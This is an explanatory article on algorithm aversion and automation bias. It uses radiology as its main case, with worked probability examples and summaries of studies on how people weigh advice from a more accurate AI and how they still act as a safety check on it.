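# Algorithm aversion and overreliance: deferring to a more accurate AI while keeping people as a safety check

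## Two opposite complaints about people who work with a better machine

Algorithm aversion and overreliance are opposite errors in how people use advice from a computer. Algorithm aversion means favouring human judgment over an algorithm that has proved more accurate. Overreliance means following incorrect AI output when one could have recognised the error. Researchers who worry about aversion want people to follow the machine more, while those who worry about overreliance want people to check it more carefully. These aims conflict most when the machine is better than the person using it.

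A radiologist is checking a chest scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. An AI that she knows has outscored most radiologists in testing has flagged a clot, but she sees nothing wrong at that spot. She can override the AI, which means departing from its recommendation on a particular case, and report a clean scan. A psychologist might then accuse her of algorithm aversion for relying on her own judgment when it is less accurate than the AI's. If she instead signs the AI's finding against her own reading, a safety researcher might accuse her of rubber-stamping, which means approving AI output after a review that would have approved it whether or not it was right.

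She has to do one or the other, and both accusations have some merit. So can people defer to a model that predicts better than they do and still serve as a check on it?

Radiology is a good field in which to study this problem, because hospitals already face it there. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, and Knowable Magazine puts radiology's share at about three-quarters. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that most such tools support a radiologist rather than work alone. Co-author Pranav Rajpurkar summed up the result as "We're stuck between distrust and dependence" in a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

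### The setting, with numbers

Every case has a right answer, clot or no clot, which nobody knows for certain when the decision falls due. An AI produces a prediction. The person has information of her own. Some of it overlaps with the AI's, since both work from the same scan, and some may be contextual information, meaning relevant facts about the case that the person has and the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on an X-ray: it is probably pus from pneumonia, but if the patient's history shows no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely. The person then makes the final decision. (Even the right answer is often an approximation. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the averaged judgment of five specialists.)

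Suppose 1,000 patients have the scan and 100 of them have a clot. The base rate, the share of cases where the answer is yes, is then 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that the AI matches the pooled results that *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites for systems of this type. It then flags 88% of the scans that show a clot (its sensitivity) and passes 86% of the scans that don't (its specificity).

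| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 88 | 126 | 214 |
| AI flags nothing | 12 | 774 | 786 |

The 126 healthy patients with a flag are false positives, and the 12 missed clots are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all cases the AI gets right, which here is 862 in 1,000, or 86.2%. A program that never flagged anybody would score 90% and miss every clot, which is one reason not to rely on accuracy alone. The table also partly supports the radiologist, because only 88 of the 214 flagged patients, about 41%, have a clot. If a condition is rare enough, an AI that is right in 86% of all cases can still be wrong in most of its alarms.

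Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 40% of the scans scored at 40% show a clot.

Evidence is easier to combine using odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as often it appears when the answer is yes as when it is no. For the AI's flag, that is 0.88 divided by 0.14, or about 6.3. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.70, or a probability of 41%, as before. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into a sum. Here, −2.20 for the base rate plus 1.84 for the flag gives −0.36. Researchers like this form because it lets them estimate how much weight a person puts on each term.

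The radiologist also looks at the scan herself. Suppose a scan that looks this clean to her is five times as common among patients without a clot as among patients with one. If her evidence were independent of the AI's, the odds of a clot would fall from 0.70 to 0.14, a probability of about 12%. In reality the two overlap, so dividing the odds by five is only approximate.

Whether a 12% chance of pulmonary embolism is low enough to report a clean scan depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a decision-maker should act as though the condition is present whenever its odds exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues put mortality from pulmonary embolism above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it, so a miss does serious harm. A 12% chance is odds of about 0.14. If a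 miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05 and she should go along with the AI's flag, even though she believes, correctly, that the AI is probably wrong. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold is 0.20 and she should override the flag, although her belief is the same.

Another common measure is the AUC, the area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The curve plots the share of real clots a system catches against the share of healthy patients it flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. The AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists who took part. AUC measures only ranking, so halving every probability a well-calibrated system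 produces would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC.

### Who complains, and what they want

The people who complain about overrides are mostly psychologists and economists, who judge by average results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion*, which found that forecasters often choose a less accurate human over a better statistical model, even after seeing the model outperform the human. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who set bail with an algorithm's advice. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant private information. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the general pattern to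 lay readers with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it. It also grants that rubber-stamping feels wrong even where it may be the best policy statistically.

On the other side, human-factors researchers (who study how people operate machines), lawyers and AI safety researchers want someone to catch the machine's failures. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Recent worry leans towards misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and cites signs of it in medical diagnosis. The legal concern is what counts as oversight. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), having to click "approve" on every decision does not make someone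 an overseer if they do it without genuine judgment. Such approval may even do harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a hospital where doctors sign off an AI's plans, which makes patients trust the diagnoses more without improving them.

The risk of being sued also seems, so far, to push radiologists towards agreeing with the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. A little over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Jurors were therefore more likely to side against a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI, but not one who agreed with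 a wrong AI.

These numbers depend on the details of the case. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told how often the AI's negative results are wrong. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found that American laypeople, German laypeople and German physicians all rated a doctor as less reasonable for rejecting AI advice that matched standard care. When the AI recommended something nonstandard, they rated accepting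 and rejecting it as about equally reasonable.

All of these studies use vignettes in which a patient was harmed. Overrides that turn out to be right don't lead to lawsuits. Still, in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents reported concern about their legal position when overriding the AI.

The dispute is hard to settle from the outside because the same behaviour can support either complaint. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans at a large hospital system that had brought in an AI to detect pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right and got over an early aversion, or they may have stopped looking so carefully. The researchers raise both possibilities,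 and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Labelling each decision by its outcome doesn't fully solve this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, coded following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, a narrower use of that term than usual. In the larger sample, the rates were 9.0% for automation bias and 45.1% for algorithm aversion; in the smaller, they were 3.9% and 44.4%. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that people err far more by rejecting advice than by following it. But participants couldn't be sure whether the advice was right when they chose. Someone who always relies on their own judgment would be coded as showing algorithm aversion in some cases and as correctly rejecting advice in others, without changing their behaviour.

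### Accurate on average, right on this case, safe to leave alone

The claims "the AI is more accurate", "the AI is right in this case" and "nobody needs to watch the AI" each need separate evidence, though people easily infer each from the one before.

An AI that is more accurate than people on average can still be less accurate on some kinds of cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mostly safety researchers at Google DeepMind, built an AI to check facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences. It was right on 87.7% of them, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it scored 60.5% and the humans 71.3%. A rater who knew only that the AI was better overall would have deferred to it on those 280 and done worse. The AI's confidence score, which was fairly well calibrated, was enough to identify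 these sentences without knowing the right answers. The humans were still wrong on more than a quarter of them, so confidence scores can improve the odds of choosing the right judgment but can't show whether the AI or the humans are right in a particular case.

Whether a system is safe to run unsupervised depends on how it fails and whether anything else would stop those failures. Two AIs could have the same accuracy, but one might miss clots at random while the other misses every clot on scans from one particular machine. A hospital could reasonably treat them very differently. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how a system will perform on cases unlike those in the test.

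People working with a machine can become more accurate on average while catching fewer of its errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had committees of three people judge 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. In one condition, Google's Gemini model split each task into parts and answered most of them. With this help, the committees' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

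Gemini was wrong on roughly 365 of every 1,000 items. On those, the helped committees gave about 53 fewer right answers, and on the rest they gave about 73 more, for a net gain of 20. Someone who wants good average decisions should accept that trade, but the helped committees corrected about two-fifths fewer of Gemini's mistakes, which is a loss for anyone relying on them to catch those mistakes. On a set of detailed unsafe plans, accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 84.9%. The comparison between conditions was observational, so the help may not explain all of the change. Even so, a rising average can hide a falling catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects).

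*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper that draws on policing, argues that it is incoherent to expect both the productivity of automated analysis and the safety of human judgment over that analysis, because a person has to redo the work to verify it properly, and then the machine has saved no work. The paper makes this argument about general-purpose AI and accepts that people can oversee narrow tools built for a role they understand. The radiologist's tool is narrow, and she has read the scan without it. But her reading is the only check she can offer, and on average it is less accurate than the tool's.

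## Algorithm aversion: what it is and when it is a mistake

Complaints that people reject better predictions are much older than today's AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as parole violations and academic performance. In clinical prediction, an expert judges a case after reviewing its facts. In statistical prediction, a formula fitted to past cases combines the facts in a fixed way. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria for including them were (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

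Later reviews of many more studies found the same. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found algorithms about 10% more accurate on average, according to Dietvorst and colleagues. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that weighted sums of the facts beat clinical intuition even when somebody picks the weights by feel or makes them all equal.

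Experts have sometimes reacted badly to formulas that outperform them. When a formula predicted the price of mature Bordeaux better than wine tasters could, the trade's reaction was "somewhere between violent and hysterical", according to a description that Bishop and Trout quote in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. They sum up the research in the rule that, given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts, and usually more so. The rule applies only when the evidence is the same, and experts often have information that the formula doesn't use.

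### Broken legs

Meehl gave an example of when it is sensible to override a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. That fact is easy to verify and settles the question on its own, and it is so rare that a formula fitted to past evenings would not include it.

Most facts that a formula leaves out are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. A 90% chance of going out is odds of 9 to 1, so a new fact makes staying in the better guess only if it is more than nine times as common before evenings at home as before evenings out. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. Suppose instead that the professor complained of being tired, and that such complaints are twice as common before evenings at home. The complaint lowers the odds of going out to 4.5 to 1, which is still an 82% chance, so it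 doesn't justify reversing the prediction.

People who treat facts like this as broken legs can introduce many errors, even if they catch every real broken leg. Suppose the formula predicts a cinema trip on 1,000 evenings, and on five of them the person has a broken leg. An observer overrides the formula 50 times, including on all five of those evenings. On the other 45, the formula would have been right about 40 times. The observer has corrected about 10 errors and introduced about 40.

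People see so many exceptions because every case has some unusual feature if you look for one, and because they seem to think they are good at spotting the features that matter, at least when the case is a person. In two of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants predicted how well business students had done and rated human forecasters as better than a statistical model at detecting exceptions. The human forecasts in this task had a correlation of 0.16 with the real results, against 0.53 for the model (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Other participants, who made predictions about US states instead of students, did not rate humans as better at detecting exceptions.

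Most of the bail judges mentioned earlier had the same problem outside the laboratory. But a few of them did better than the algorithm, so a rule against all overrides would have blocked some that were justified because the judge knew something important that the algorithm didn't.

### What happens after people see the model err

Such overrides concern single cases. In five experiments with 2,367 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues studied the broader choice of whether to rely on the model at all.

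In the first study, people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates from application data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38.

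Seeing the model perform made people less likely to bet on it. This held even for people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, although 83% of them, across the five experiments, had seen the model forecast more accurately than the human. Among those who had seen this, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The drop also appeared in a task about airline traffic in which human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

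The effect has limits. In the largest experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Most of this subgroup bet on the model, which was the better forecaster, though the share was lower among those who had seen it perform (55%) than among those who had not (63%).

Some loss of confidence in the model was also justified. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got only six right. They were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting almost 17 and getting about two. But people's reactions to the errors look biased. The model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while the larger human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

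The same researchers then found a cheap way to make people accept an imperfect model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to take the model's forecasts as they stood or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. A second experiment varied the size of the allowance:

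| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, because more of them used it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, in which 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. When people could adjust the model, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference to their choice.

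Letting people make small adjustments to a model's forecasts is very good for average accuracy but less useful as a human safety check. Although people feel more comfortable with this arrangement, someone who can move a forecast by only two percentiles can't correct a model that is wrong by 40.

### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. They object to the common reading of the first set of experiments as proof that humans distrust algorithms in general.

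Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is told "163", and changes the guess to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 45%. On this task, people gave advice an average weight of 45% when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when the same advice was labelled as coming from other people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when they predicted song rankings (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

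The two sets of findings are compatible. Nobody in Logg's experiments had seen the algorithm perform. Dietvorst's participants who had seen neither the model nor the human perform also preferred the model, or were about evenly split between the two. So people seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, and less willing once they see it make mistakes.

People can appreciate algorithms and still give their advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, the first group should have moved their estimates halfway towards the advice and the second group all the way. The first group moved 24% of the way and the second 34%. The second group gave its advice more weight than the first but still showed under-response, which means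 moving one's judgment less towards a prediction than the evidence warrants.

Logg and colleagues gave the same questions to 301 laypeople online and 70 professionals who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the laypeople. The accuracy result is less certain than the finding about how little weight they gave advice, because it rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them.

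Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that people's preference for AI or a human depends heavily on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task needs no personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. People favour AI for tasks such as forecasting sales. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the evidence comes from more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and coders rated each situation on both conditions.

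*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results on consumers' reactions to AI, from 76,142 people. On average, people leaned slightly against AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the human option would be higher than a random rating of the AI about 56% of the time. The resistance varied with context and was changing rapidly, and the analysis attributes part of it to how researchers run their studies.

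Neither average measures how often people make a mistake. A study can show that people prefer a human without showing that the human was less accurate or that people cared only about accuracy.

### Four reasons for the same refusal

A radiologist who keeps overriding a more accurate AI may dislike machines, judge their errors too harshly, think too highly of herself, or never have had the chance to learn how good the AI is. Her record of overrides could look the same whichever of these is the reason.

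If she dislikes machines, she should give the same advice more weight when she thinks a colleague wrote it. Logg's experiments tested this by swapping the labels on identical advice. For numerical estimates, people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Dislike is a more plausible explanation where people have moral objections. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives bail decisions and medical treatment as examples, and lists the wish to control one's own choices as a separate reason for aversion.

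Harsh judgment of machine errors would show up as a change over time. A doctor would start out using the AI, then stop after seeing it miss an obvious clot, though she would forgive a colleague for the same miss. Telling her that the AI makes fewer errors than she does may not be enough, since most of Dietvorst's participants who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the algorithm outperform them.

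Overconfidence in one's own judgment has little to do with the algorithm. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and had people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. The two groups had nearly the same confidence in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. An overconfident radiologist would also ignore a good colleague, so making the AI seem friendlier or more trustworthy would not address the problem.

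The fourth reason, missing feedback, can cause algorithm aversion even in people with no bias against machines. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this mathematically. A doctor decides, case after case, whether to do a biopsy, based on her own opinion and a machine's recommendation. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She does a biopsy whenever the chance of disease looks high enough, and only a biopsy shows her whether the machine was right. She then updates her belief about the machine using Bayes' rule, multiplying odds as in the pulmonary embolism example.

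Here is how that goes wrong, with invented numbers. A better machine would flag 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a worse machine 80% and 20%. One patient in ten has the disease. Suppose the machine is in fact the better kind, and that the doctor currently trusts it enough to do whatever it recommends. Over 1,000 patients, this happens:

| Machine's advice | Truth | Patients | Does she find out? | Effect of each known result on the odds that the machine is better |
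|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Disease | 90 | Yes | × 1.125 |
| Biopsy | Healthy | 90 | Yes | × 0.5 |
| No biopsy | Healthy | 810 | No | × 1.125 |
| No biopsy | Disease | 10 | No | × 0.5 |

Each hit raises the odds that the machine is accurate only slightly, by a factor of 1.125 (0.9 divided by 0.8), because a worse machine would get most of those cases right too. Each false alarm halves the odds, because a worse machine makes twice as many. All four rows together would strongly favour the machine, but she sees only the first two, so she gives it no credit for the 810 healthy patients it correctly left alone. The 90 halvings far outweigh the 90 small increases, and her trust collapses.

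Once her trust is low enough, she goes back to doing biopsies on her own judgment. She then learns the truth about every patient she finds suspicious, including some the machine would have cleared, so she can count its correct negatives as well as its false alarms. If the machine is better than she is, her trust recovers, she starts following it again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if cases needing action are rare enough, which with these numbers means up to about 40% of patients. Above that level, she eventually learns that the machine is better. If the machine is worse than she is and cases needing action are common enough, she may become permanently convinced that it is better.

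In the model, whether people who override a machine find out if it was right depends on the direction of the override. A doctor who does a biopsy when the machine recommends none will find out, but if she decides against a biopsy it recommends, she learns nothing. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's flag and reports a clean scan usually doesn't find out either, unless the patient comes back.

The doctor in the model makes the mistake of updating only on the cases she can verify. She could learn something by counting flags, since the better machine flags 180 patients in 1,000 and the worse one flags 260. A hospital could also follow up a random sample of the patients nobody acted on. But feedback won't prevent every refusal. Dietvorst's participants learned the true result for every practice forecast they saw, and many still turned against the better forecaster.

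### Which refusals are mistakes

Sunstein and Gaffe point out that people use "algorithm aversion" for three different situations. Preferring the human looks like a mistake when the algorithm is more accurate, seems right when it is less accurate, and could be either when nobody knows which is more accurate. The definition used here covers only the first situation. Even then, they say only that the preference "appears" to be a mistake, because there may be a good reason to favour the human in the particular case.

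A patient may want a human doctor to read her scan even though the AI is more accurate. If her reason is that she thinks the doctor will find more clots, she is mistaken. She may think this because she believes a formula can't treat her as an individual. Participants predicting student success also rated humans as better at treating each student individually, but the human forecasts were much less accurate. Perhaps, though, she knows the AI is more accurate and wants someone who can answer her questions and take responsibility for the result. She is then accepting a higher risk of a missed diagnosis in exchange for something she values, which isn't an error if she knows roughly how much higher the risk is. She may not need to accept that risk if a doctor can explain the AI's reading to her. A doctor who rejects the AI on her behalf without asking can't justify the added risk in this way,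 because she hasn't chosen it.

A user may accept that the AI is 86% accurate overall but doubt that the figure applies to this case. The psychologist Gordon Allport similarly argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that further facts about the person could change the number, but without them, the uniqueness of the case gives no reason to go higher or lower. Every case is unique, so if uniqueness were a reason to set the figure aside, it would justify ignoring all statistics, including the user's own record of past successes.

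The doubt is reasonable if the user can name a relevant difference between this case and the ones the AI was tested on. Perhaps the hospital tested the AI on adults and the patient is a child, or the scan comes from a machine that the test didn't include. Such a difference shows only that the AI may be less accurate than usual. To justify an override, the user also needs some reason to think that human judgment holds up better on such cases, as it did on the low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking experiment described earlier. A radiologist who has read thousands of children's scans has such a reason, but one who has read very few may do no better than the AI.

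The professional who bears the liability is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor believes that the AI's recommendation is best for her patient, but rejects it because she expects to be sued if it goes wrong. She isn't mistaken about the algorithm, but she may be mistaken about the law, since the mock-jury and survey studies described earlier found little evidence that rejecting an AI's advice protects a doctor.

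If her fear is justified, her refusal makes sense for her but is bad for the patient. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't change her estimate of the chance of disease, but it makes her count the harm to herself when she decides how sure she needs to be before acting. More evidence that the AI is accurate won't change her decision, because she already believes it is. A hospital or legislature that wants a different decision would have to change the consequences she faces for each kind of error.

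## Radiologists who underweight an accurate AI

In Logg's experiments, the people who gave good algorithmic advice too little weight were mostly laypeople guessing at things outside their work. Agarwal and colleagues found the same under-response among radiologists doing their own job. They also found a second mistake that affects how to address the first. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence even though it rested partly on what they had already seen. A radiologist who does this can do worse with accurate advice than with none.

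### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues first released the study as a working paper in 2023 and were still updating it in August 2026. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The scans were chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. For each patient, the participants used a slider to give the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the scans.

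In the experiment's four conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI, CheXpert, is a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding using only the image, so the history is contextual information that the AI lacks.

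Before starting, participants read how the AI had performed against radiologists in earlier tests, looked at 50 sample X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate. Dislike or ignorance of the AI therefore does not obviously explain how they used it.

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so comparing some who had the AI with others who didn't would have required a huge number of them. Instead, each radiologist worked both with and without it, under one of three designs:

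| Radiologists | What each one did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 per condition | No reader saw the same patient with and without the AI |
| 33 | Read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Readers might remember the AI's earlier prediction |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look might help by itself |

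Memory of earlier sessions doesn't seem to have skewed the results. Readers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the averaged judgment of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. They read the X-rays and histories of all 324 patients, and Agarwal and colleagues counted a finding as present if the average probability the five gave it was above 50%.

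The claim that the AI is better than most radiologists depends on which standard is used. Against the specialists' standard, its AUC of 0.85 beat 78% of participants. But in more than a quarter of cases, the specialists' average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%, and without those cases the AI beat 61% of participants. When the researchers instead built the standard from other participants' averaged readings, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of participants. That standard probably makes the participants look better than they are, because they may share habits that the specialists don't. Still, the AI may have been only about as good as a typical participant.

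### What happened when readers saw the AI's prediction

Seeing the AI's prediction shrank the gap between radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by about 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve. Agarwal and colleagues measure error as the distance between the reported probability and the right answer, so a radiologist who says 30% when the finding is present is off by 70 points. The average error was about 23 points without any help. With the AI, it was 0.3 points higher, which is well within the margin of error, and readings took about 4% longer.

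Clinical history reduced the average error by 4%, or 0.9 points. This suggests that readers have useful information that the AI lacks, but the specialists who set the standard had seen the history too. Against a standard built from participants who saw only the X-ray, the history made no significant difference. (A standard set without the history can't give much credit for using it, so this isn't strong evidence that the history is useless.)

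Readers moved towards a predictor that was better than most of them but did not become more accurate overall, because the AI helped on some cases and did harm on others. Seeing its prediction made readers more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, and less accurate when it put the probability between 20% and 60%. The effect also depended on what readers thought without the AI, which helped those who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that the finding was absent. The broad pattern held under the alternative standards too.

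Readers could have done better with the same information. A statistical formula that combines a reader's unaided probability estimate with the AI's prediction reaches an AUC of 0.88, which beats 86% of participants. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the gap, since offering some participants a chance to win $120 for accurate answers made no significant difference to their accuracy.

### How much weight readers gave the AI

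To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how readers combine the two sources, using the log-odds introduced earlier:

*reported log-odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × the reader's own log-odds*

Here, *b* is the weight on the AI's information and *d* is the weight on the reader's own. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and uses the right likelihood ratio. In this model, automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias, a term usually used more broadly, means that *b* is larger than *d*.

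The right likelihood ratio for the AI's score depends on what the radiologist has already seen in the scan. Suppose the AI gives a high score to 45% of all patients who have a finding and to 5% of those who don't, so that a high score has a likelihood ratio of 9. The AI and the radiologist are reading the same image, so healthy patients whose scans look suspicious to her will often get high scores from the AI too. Among patients whose scans look to her like the one she is reading, the AI might give a high score to 60% of those with the finding and 20% of those without, which is a ratio of only 3. She should use 3, because she has already taken account of how the scan looks. Using 9 would count part of the evidence twice, an error called signal dependence neglect.

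Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the weights because 68 of the radiologists had read the same patients both with and without the AI. The unaided reading gave the reader's own log-odds, and the aided reading gave her log-odds after she saw the AI's prediction. A machine-learning model estimated how far the prediction should have moved her. They then compared a version of their model of the readers in which readers ignore the overlap with two versions in which readers allow for it. The first version fitted much better, with a misfit score of about 3, compared with 32 and 29 for the other two. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

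Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of the finding, which is odds of 0.25, and then sees the AI's high score:

| How she combines the evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.25 | 20% |
| Gives the AI full weight, as separate evidence (ratio of 9) | 2.25 | 69% |
| Uses the estimated weights, still with a ratio of 9 | 0.52 | 34% |
| Combines the evidence correctly (ratio of 3) | 0.75 | 43% |

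With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only about 1.8. She ends up at 34%, which is too low, but by much less than someone who thought the right answer was 69% would believe. Her two mistakes partly cancel out, because she overestimates how much new evidence the AI provides and then gives it little weight. If somebody persuaded her to trust the AI fully and she still ignored the overlap, she would go from 9 points too low to 26 points too high.

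### When accurate advice makes a reader worse

On its own, automation neglect can make good advice less useful, but it can't make it harmful. Suppose the same reader correctly uses a ratio of 3 but gives it only half weight. She moves from 20% to 30% when she should move to 43%. That is still an improvement, because she has moved towards the right answer without passing it. Her decisions can't get worse either. If 30% is enough to make her recommend treatment, 43% would have been enough too, so a perfect reasoner would also have changed any decision she changes. But a reader who gives the AI too much weight can overshoot 43% and act on a probability that the evidence doesn't support.

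The proof of this by Agarwal and colleagues assumes that the radiologist keeps full weight on her own view (*d* = 1), but the estimate of *d* is slightly lower, at 0.88. When *d* is below 1, seeing the AI's prediction moves her probability estimate slightly towards 50% even if the prediction is uninformative, which could occasionally change a decision for no good reason.

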